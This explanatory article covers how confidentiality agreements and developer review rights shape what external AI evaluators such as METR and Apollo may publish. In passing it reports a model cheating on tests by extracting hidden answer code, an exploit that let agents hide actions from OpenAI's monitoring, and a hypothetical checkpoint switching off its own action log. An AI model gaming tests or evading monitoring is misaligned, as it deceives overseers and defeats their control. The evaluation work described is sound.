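# Confidentiality agreements and the publication of dissenting findings by external AI evaluators

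## What external AI evaluators do and what counts as dissent

An external AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews the company's claims about their safety. The companies that train and release the most capable ("frontier") models, known as developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Outside testing of unreleased models took hold with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. It usually takes place under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal whatever the contract defines as confidential. The evaluator sees things that the public cannot, and the developer gains a say over what the evaluator may publish. If an evaluator concludes that a developer is wrong about the safety of its model, the NDA may therefore limit who learns of it.

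### Who the evaluators are

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Nonprofits do much of the work that reaches the public. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Transluce studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, SecureBio tests for biological skills that a weapon-maker could misuse, and Redwood Research works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives.

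Commercial firms also work as evaluators. Irregular tests models' ability to attack computer systems. The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, which means its staff work inside Anthropic with access to internal systems and employees. Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. Governments run evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

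An evaluator's freedom to disagree depends partly on their role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes three roles for outsiders. In confirmation, they check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, they investigate the same question with their own methods. In supplementation, they lend expertise to an internal test. An expert in this last role may never write a report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes panels of biology specialists who tried the company's models and scored the help they got in surveys, which OpenAI then used in its own assessment. When outsiders reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest, and so acknowledged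 some of the disagreement itself.

### One engagement, from invitation to publication

Evaluators can test a released model without the developer's involvement. METR lists its evaluations of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships, and those of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as done without company involvement. But only the developer can provide a model before release or a version without safeguards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that the company controls the terms whether it agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one.

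METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, is an example of how the stages follow one another. METR worked under what it calls a standard NDA. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (evidently one without the usual restraints), and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot.

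METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR called none of these estimates robust. It still concluded, from other scores OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

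OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before METR could post it. METR reports an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. This is an approval right, a contractual power to permit or forbid publication, which is much stronger than a right to comment on a draft. The evidence that OpenAI used this right mildly comes from METR, which wants further access, though METR volunteered the limits of its own independence in the same note.

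Other engagements also produce private reports. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

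A system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It often summarizes what outside evaluators found. A risk report is a developer's written argument that its models pose a stated level of risk. An evaluator who reviews a risk report may run no tests. The work resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, in which the reviewer traces each step from the evidence to the conclusion and looks for flaws, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

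### Degrees of dissent

An evaluator dissents when it states that it rejects, doubts or could not verify a developer's conclusion. The definition includes "could not verify" because readers tend to assume that an outside test confirmed the conclusion. Dissent also requires a conclusion to dispute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which might include a claim that a company's models have never tried to undermine its controls during internal use. An evaluator unwilling to endorse that claim can dissent more or less strongly.

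The mildest response is for the evaluator to list what it could not examine. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four and cut down its assessment to fit. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, which notes that independent work often needs at least 20 business days.

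A limit on an evaluation's scope can prevent the evaluator from reaching any conclusion. In December 2026 Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed his team's embedded assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo to report that it could reach no conclusion.

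A reservation about the evidence is stronger, because the evaluator has examined the evidence and found that it is not enough to support the conclusion. METR's remarks on its time-horizon figures are an example, although they were about METR's own measurements and METR accepted OpenAI's broader assessment.

Another form of dissent is a risk estimate that differs from the developer's. Identifying one takes care, because the two parties may be answering slightly different questions. OpenAI's system card puts all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while METR wrote that Sol did not meet the higher "Critical" threshold. The statements are compatible, but METR's does not confirm OpenAI's, and a reader who skimmed both could easily think it did.

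Advice not to release a model goes further still, because it concerns a decision as well as a fact. An evaluator and a developer could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is for the developer to judge.

Withdrawal from the engagement is the strongest step and possibly the hardest for outsiders to interpret. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. Withdrawing does not end an evaluator's duty of confidentiality. If the evaluator may not explain itself, the public sees only that no report appeared, which would also happen if the developer had never invited it or the testing time had run out. So a scope limit in a published report, though a weaker step, may tell readers more than an unannounced withdrawal.

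### Who hears about it

A finding can reach the developer's staff, its board, a government body or the public, and a contract can allow disclosure to some of these audiences but not others.

The developer's staff nearly always learn of a finding, since they receive the draft or the private report, and they are the people who can fix the fault. METR and Redwood found, among other things, an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public knows about the exploit from the evaluators' summary. OpenAI had the right to remove specified passages from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

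The board matters because it can overrule the managers whose conclusion the evaluator disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, sets out an unusually explicit route for disagreements about access or redactions. They go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, including any about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the agreement bars Transluce from publishing even if they are alarming.

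Anthropic also had a way for external feedback to reach its board, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy at the time. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided to deploy a model, they would first share that decision and any external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The policy promised the public only key information, without sensitive details.

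Whether a government learns of a test result depends heavily on who did the testing. A state institute's own staff learn the result first-hand, but when a private evaluator does the testing, the developer may decide whether the government sees it. When Scale AI, a commercial firm, announced that it would test models under an agreement with the American institute, it advertised that developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Contracts can exempt legally required disclosures and whistleblowing from confidentiality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends putting that exception in writing, so that evaluators know the NDA does not forbid a protected disclosure. The paper also expects friction, because developers may want notice and a chance to review such disclosures first, and tight rules of that sort could delay or discourage a warning.

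The public receives evaluators' findings last, and usually in the least detail. OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications by its outside assessors for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several full reports have come out under that rule, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality. Evaluators need unreleased models, internal test results and versions that will answer harmful requests, and developers would share less if they feared these would reach the public or a rival. Hurel and colleagues, whose paper had Google's support, list leaks of intellectual property and model theft among the dangers of outside access. Evaluators accept much of this. METR calls it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material, and SecureBio voluntarily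 withholds hazardous biological details. The case for publication is that without it, nobody else can check the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, argues that trust in AI development depends on the public seeing what the tests measured and how the results shaped decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto bad results. The two sides disagree mainly about conclusions that rest on secret evidence, since few people on either side want to publish trade secrets or recipes for pathogens. The statement "We think this model is more dangerous than its maker says" reveals no trade secret, but if the evaluator reached that view from non-public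 information, an NDA like the one METR signed lets the developer block its publication.

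## What the confidentiality agreements cover

Most of what outsiders know about the wording of these agreements comes from OpenAI. On 19 November 2025, in an appendix to its post on external testing, it published three passages from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI called the passages illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract. Two bind a "Supplier" who performs "Services", while the third concerns a "Researcher" and uses different terms, such as "Proprietary Information" instead of "Confidential Information". OpenAI did not say which evaluators each passage applies to, and it left out several definitions on which the passages depend. An evaluator bound by the supplier clauses may lack an exception that appears only in the researcher clause, but outsiders cannot tell which evaluators are in that position.

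### What counts as confidential

The supplier clauses make three kinds of information confidential. The first is anything about OpenAI, from its finances to its research, that the evaluator receives or can access through its work. The second is the evaluator's own work product. OpenAI did not print the definition of that term, but it presumably includes test results, notes and draft reports, so a finding becomes OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator makes it. The third is the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator whose report OpenAI has blocked cannot freely quote the clause that OpenAI relied on. The evaluator could quote the appendix, because information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator is exempt, but confirming that it had signed those words would reveal the terms of its own contract.

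The supplier clauses also cover "Non-Public Models", including individual versions and snapshots, and everything those models produce. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, regardless of when the test took place. A transcript could therefore stop counting as the output of a non-public model once OpenAI releases the model publicly.

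These duties do not cover information that is public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. Many NDAs also exempt information the recipient develops independently. The researcher clause does so only if the people who did the work had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. The printed supplier clauses have no such exemption. They also bar the evaluator from using confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI, which could limit its ability to follow up a finding on its own later.

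### Approval before publication

The supplier clauses let an evaluator use its work non-commercially for research, academic publication, science or education. The evaluator must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent, and must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The approval condition is the broadest of the three because it applies even to a text that contains nothing confidential. It seems to cover private messages to government officials as well as published reports. The printed clause lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for an answer. OpenAI says it aims to check confidentiality and accuracy, but it could adopt a stricter practice without breaching the clause.

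It is not entirely clear whether the permitted purposes cover public warnings. A technical report is plainly research, but a newspaper interview in which an evaluator urges a developer to withdraw a model might not count as educational. Under the same clause, either the evaluator "retains" its right to use the work or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI owns the results under some of its contracts.

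The researcher clause is less restrictive. It lets an evaluator include results in a noncommercial research or academic publication without approval if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version need written approval.

### The two-year limit and disclosure required by law

Under the researcher clause, the duty of secrecy ends two years after the information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the trade secret does. American law broadly treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's training methods could easily qualify. The bare fact that a model deceived its testers seems a much weaker candidate, although a developer might argue that the details reveal something about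 its methods. The printed supplier clauses contain no time limit.

The researcher clause also permits disclosures that a law or a court order requires. The evaluator must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and try to limit what it discloses. This exception would cover a response to a subpoena but not a voluntary warning to a regulator, which would need protection elsewhere in the contract or in whistleblower law. Exceptions for legally required disclosures are common in commercial contracts, so the full supplier agreements may well have one that OpenAI did not publish.

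### One fault in two versions of a model

An invented case shows how the clauses combine. In March an evaluator tests a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. In 40 of 100 trials the checkpoint switches off the log that records its actions. The evaluator reports this to OpenAI. In May OpenAI releases the finished model. The evaluator buys ordinary access, repeats the test and sees the same behaviour in 25 of 100 trials. The table lists five things the evaluator might want to publish.

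| Statement | Before release | After release | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The checkpoint switched off its log in 40 of 100 trials." | Needs approval | Needs approval | Researcher clause: free unless a trade secret. Supplier clauses: needs approval |
| "The released model did so in 25 of 100 trials." | No result yet | Researcher clause: free. Supplier clauses: probably free if the retest is outside the contract | As after release |
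| "OpenAI knew about this before release." | Needs approval | Probably needs approval | Researcher clause: probably free. Supplier clauses: probably needs approval |
| "We consider this model unsafe." | Needs approval | Probably free if it rests only on the retest | As after release, with more evidence available under the researcher clause |
| "Our contract stops us from saying more." | Supplier clauses: needs approval. Researcher clause: unknown | The same | The same |

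Once a model is released, the evaluator may discuss it, but not the earlier checkpoint, a separate snapshot that the public never received. Readers can therefore learn that the product has a fault without learning that the evaluator found it two months before the launch. The comparison between versions also stays confidential, even though the fall from 40 to 25 might show, to OpenAI's credit, that it had partly fixed the fault.

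The wording is less clear if the evaluator tested the final version shortly before its release. OpenAI has given evaluators both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. The supplier definition goes by the publication date, so a launch candidate stops being non-public once OpenAI releases it. The researcher clause supports the same reading, since the result comes from the version that is now on sale. But in *Survey Responses* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI wrote that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently, whereas results from testing before release are under NDA or need prior approval. By that account, an evaluator who wanted to publish without approval would have to repeat the whole test after the launch, even if the model were identical.

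The evaluator also has to know that the version it tested is the one the developer launched. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer may have commercial reasons to obscure which version it supplied, and could even swap versions between the test and the launch. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let an evaluator match the two without learning anything about how the developer built them.

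Evaluators often measure the worst that a model could do in biology or cyberattacks by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. OpenAI does not sell these versions to the public, so both sets of clauses, read literally, keep the results confidential even after the ordinary model is on sale. Yet those results may be the best evidence of what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Under the researcher clause, confidentiality would end when the two-year limit expires, except for trade secrets.

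Even the retest of the released model carries some risk under the supplier clauses. The evaluator learned what to look for from the checkpoint, and it may use confidential information only in its work for OpenAI. OpenAI's survey answer suggests it would not object to a follow-up test done "independently", but OpenAI did not explain whether that includes a test the evaluator designed with confidential knowledge. An evaluator could reduce the risk by giving the retest to colleagues who never saw the checkpoint. If OpenAI commissioned the retest under the same contract, the results would presumably be work product, and therefore confidential whether or not the model had been released.

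The start of the two-year period is also hard to determine. Under the researcher clause, the period runs from the disclosure of each piece of information, so the restrictions on material that OpenAI shared in March and in May end on different dates. The evaluator produced the figure of 40 in 100 itself, so it is unclear when, or whether, OpenAI "disclosed" it. An evaluator that guesses wrong about this, or about what counts as a trade secret, risks a claim for breach of contract. Two years is a long time for AI models. The Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI on GPT-5 in November 2025 and on GPT-5.5 eight months later. After two years, a finding about a checkpoint could still be useful to historians and regulators, but it would come too late for people deciding whether to use the model.

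### Terms at other developers and at government institutes

Reuters reported in October 2026 that it had seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters did not name the parties or print the definition of confidential information, so the report confirms that such a requirement exists outside the excerpts OpenAI chose but doesn't show how far it extends. The definition matters because information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of the developers' past dealings who spoke to Reuters.

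For most other developers, only one-line summaries of the agreements are public, not the contract terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares arrangements as of November 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers. Evaluators of Anthropic's and xAI's models could publish after company review and possible redaction. Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once it had released the model. The evaluator it named was an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which may have its own reasons for discretion. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators. They could choose their methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, and the comparison includes no rule on whether the evaluators could publish anything themselves. The institute found no information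 for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

These summaries leave out the definitions, deadlines and exceptions that determined most of the entries in the table above. For example, "after company review" could mean that the developer may only comment on a draft, or that it may refuse permission to publish.

Terms can also differ between projects with the same developer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes agreements with METR and with groups at Stanford and Oxford, who studied records of how people use its models. Anthropic limited its review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no other say over the findings, so the researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also reviewed the data before the researchers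 received it, and altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly those that described how users had got round its safeguards. None of the groups was testing an unreleased model, so the agreements show only that a developer can write a narrow right of review. Even this one includes "confidential information", which Anthropic's post does not define.

Confidentiality terms sometimes change after a contract is signed. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack skills, under agreements that restricted what they could share. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson replied that the partners had originally asked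 for confidentiality and that the agreements had since changed to let them share key information widely. These partners were users of the model rather than evaluators, but an evaluator who found a similar danger under such an agreement would face the same restrictions. By October 2026, Anthropic had also begun offering some evaluators working inside the company the right to publish without its approval, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

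Some evaluations can be published without the developers' approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot with several developers. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to ask for permission, though it had already agreed to some redactions.

The terms that government institutes have accepted are largely unknown. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements with it. The text of these agreements is hard to find, and the agency may not have published it. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute's agreements. Three months later, the US administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its new framework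 for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the British institute as the only outside evaluator of Claude Opus 4.7 before release, and records that evaluators could publish after review and possible redaction by Anthropic. The British institute may therefore have accepted the same kind of company review as a private evaluator. The one-line entry doesn't show whether Anthropic could have refused permission to publish, or whether the British institute could pass an unredacted finding to ministers.

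### METR's own confidentiality rules

Some limits on what an evaluator discloses come from its own rules. METR's confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The policy covers METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding as well as its access to models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know information at the most restricted level, which includes the capabilities of non-public models, the timing of evaluations and the name of the developer involved.

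When a developer gives METR a non-public model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on the evaluation can generate or read the model's output, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. These precautions limit the damage from a leak or a hacked account, but they also mean that few people inside METR can check a colleague's alarming result or notice that two developers' models share a fault.

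New METR staff practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews, and the policy gives them standard replies. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even a truthful "no" can leak information, because if an employee denies having access to one company's new model and declines to answer about another's, a listener can guess that they have access to the second.

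METR's rules on commenting about developers go further than a typical NDA. Staff may not base comments on non-public information, and they must support any comment with public evidence and say that they are doing so. They may make specific points, for example that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model scored higher than another's in METR's tests. They should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a given capability, except in official communications. METR does not give a reason for this restriction in the published passage, but a listener who heard such a statement would naturally assume that someone from METR had seen the unreleased models.

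METR's rule stops its researchers from offering sweeping opinions based on public facts, which an NDA would not normally do. Staff can still criticise a developer, and METR can make broader claims as an organisation. But the rules do not appear to let a researcher who has seen something worrying in an unreleased model say so publicly as an individual. METR published only parts of the policy, so the full policy may contain an exception.

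## How developers review and redact evaluators' reports

An evaluator under an NDA normally has to show its draft to the developer before publishing it. The developer's power over the draft can range from correcting a date to stopping publication, and readers can seldom tell from the finished text which changes came from the developer. Since August 2025, METR has attached notes to its reports that describe this process more fully than most evaluators do, so most of the evidence below comes from its work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

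### From draft to publication

The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) gives dates for each step of the review. On 11 February Anthropic sent a small METR team its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, which argued that the model was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR wrote an updated review of the revised report. METR submitted both reviews for Anthropic's formal publication review on 4 March and published them on 12 March.

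The exchange before 4 March was mostly a fact check, which is useful because only the developer can see some errors. While METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was using. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

A fact check can also remove criticism. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is good, but the public saw only the milder verdict and a footnote with the earlier counts. In March 2026 METR published both versions of its review. The second omits two significant issues and six minor ones from the first. METR also published both versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated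 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May. The updated version assumes corrections that Anthropic had yet to make, and METR recommends that readers use the original.

Evaluators sometimes drop criticisms for reasons that outsiders cannot check. METR had objected that Anthropic did not explain why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection. The published review marks the objection as resolved by private correspondence but does not include the explanation.

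After the fact check, the developer checks the report for confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual grounds for withholding information, which are that it could help malicious actors or that it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The developer may then request changes. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. The published text still says that the differences were plausibly large enough to make the older model's behaviour a weak guide to the newer one's, but it omits the facts behind that judgement.

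Under many agreements, the developer's approval is the last step before publication. METR does not give the exact date of Anthropic's approval in March, but the formal review took at most eight days.

### Commenting, redacting and blocking

A developer with a right to comment may object to anything in a draft, but the evaluator decides how to respond. A right to redact lets the developer remove specified passages, and the evaluator may then publish the rest. A right to block lets the developer stop publication. The approval rights in OpenAI's published contract clauses are rights to block.

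Suppose an evaluator concludes, from internal test results, that a developer's monitoring system would miss most attempts by a model to hide its actions. If the developer may only comment on the report, it can argue that the tests were unrealistic, but the evaluator can still publish the conclusion. If the developer may redact the report, it can remove the test results, but it can remove the conclusion only if the contract defines non-public information to include judgements drawn from non-public data. If the developer may block publication, the public may never learn that the evaluator examined the monitoring system.

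Redaction rights also differ in breadth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could veto their text or redact any part of it. A developer with that power could delete a report's conclusion and leave the introduction. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

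A developer's power to block a report can also give it more influence over the wording. When the developer suggests softer language, the evaluator has to consider that refusing could lead the developer to block the report, even if the developer never mentions this.

OpenAI says it checks drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, but the line between a fact and a conclusion is easy to dispute. A developer might correct a factual claim such as "The system failed to flag 12 of 50 attempts", but it could also call a conclusion such as "The system is inadequate" inaccurate. The evaluator settles that dispute if the developer only has a right to comment, while the developer settles it if the report needs its approval.

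### METR's notes on independence

METR's evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each carry a "note on independence". The last two notes are almost identical, so the terms already described for Sol also applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions drawn from non-public information, but the informal understanding was that it would check only for confidential material.

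In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its GPT-5 report. METR had removed details and specific wording from its "assurance checklist" (a set of statements about the model it had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato repeated that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

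If METR's account is honest, and nothing suggests otherwise, readers of these reports can be fairly sure that OpenAI did not rewrite the findings. They can be much less sure about reports that were never published. If a developer demands a different conclusion and the evaluator gives in, the evaluator cannot truthfully publish the note. If the evaluator refuses and the developer relents, the note is true. If the evaluator refuses and the developer blocks the report, no note is published. An evaluator that wrote ten reports and had one blocked could therefore truthfully include the same note in the other nine.

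The note also covers only changes made because of the review. An evaluator that expects the developer to object to a passage may leave it out of the draft and can still truthfully say that the review changed nothing.

The informal understanding is weaker protection than a contract. It depends on the people who reached it, and METR would have little recourse if OpenAI's lawyers took a stricter view of a more damaging report. There is no sign in the notes that anyone has tested it. METR's findings broadly agreed with OpenAI's position that these models fell short of the most dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI had little reason to object.

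OpenAI deserves some credit for approving a note pointing out its own power to block. But it had approved nearly the same paragraph before, and refusing would probably have looked worse.

OpenAI's legal right to block publication also covered the most important parts of these reports. METR says it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was now public, but its main conclusion about Sol rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that over the next six months OpenAI's models would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person more than 20 hours. Its published calculation gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it used confidential information from OpenAI to support the more cautious 20-hour limit. If that information had pointed to 200 hours, OpenAI could have stopped METR from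 publishing that figure.

METR warns readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight". It defends the arrangement as a way to work out the mechanics of outside evaluation before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is a reasonable case for a pilot, but METR used the same terms for Sol as for the earlier models.

### How METR judges a redaction

The redactions in the Opus 4.6 case applied to two documents. Anthropic could redact METR's review, and it also redacted its own risk report before publishing it. METR saw the full risk report and could tell the public whether Anthropic's cuts to it were fair. Anthropic had asked for this kind of commentary during the 2025 pilot, on four criteria that METR used again in March 2026:

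- Scope: what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons that the developer gives publicly.
- Balance: whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any cut bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions to the Opus 4.6 report and marked each with a footnote. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR agreed about three and found that the fourth was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety" as the reason for the fifth redaction, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic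 without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

These findings are useful because readers can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. But the criteria have gaps. Taken literally, the materiality test covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with Anthropic, so a redaction would pass even if METR's agreement depended on the hidden information. METR read the test more broadly in the 2025 pilot. It disclosed that its agreement about Claude Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information, specifically estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It also persuaded Anthropic to mention in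 the public report that METR had received this information.

The bigger gap is that the criteria apply only to passages that the developer wrote and then removed, so a developer can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the first draft. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included information that it shared only in private correspondence. The next risk report METR reviewed contained no marked redactions, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

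### How the Frontier Risk Report separated facts from conclusions

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR changed the order of the steps, settling what it could disclose before writing the public report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies could comment on the draft of the public report but not block it, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response.

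Under this procedure, a company could withhold facts about itself, but it could not strike out a sentence because it disliked METR's conclusion. However, a company that had read its private report could guess which facts would support an unwelcome conclusion and withhold those. Companies could also have METR anonymise a fact, so that readers would learn of a problem but not which company had it.

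A company could also leave the pilot until it had approved the use of any of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose its departure. In effect, each company could block any of METR's findings about itself that relied on non-public information. The report names the four companies that took part, but readers cannot know whether a fifth read its private report and withdrew.

### What a redaction statement can tell readers

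A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note on whether removed material mattered to its conclusions. For example, the Frontier Risk Report states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement gives readers some idea of how much they are missing. It may also discourage the developer from removing an alarming result, since the evaluator would disclose that something important was missing.

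METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it concedes was subjective. The companies removed a number of details that supported METR's key claims but did not meet this threshold, so METR did not mention those redactions explicitly. Each may have been minor, but a claim is easier to dismiss when it has lost several examples rather than one, and judging each redaction separately could miss this cumulative effect.

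An evaluator's statement about redactions is weakest when the developer must approve it. In the March and May 2026 reviews, METR had the right to say that material had been redacted, but Anthropic could veto the whole review, including any mention of redactions. OpenAI's supplier clauses seem to require approval even for a one-line note that OpenAI had removed something. A developer that made a damaging cut could then ask for a milder statement about it, or refuse to let one appear. A statement from METR that there were no important redactions is informative even then, because METR would be lying if it were false. If an evaluator publishes nothing, however, readers can't infer anything from the lack of a warning.

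The table sets out the publications in which METR or its staff have described the developer's powers and what came of them.

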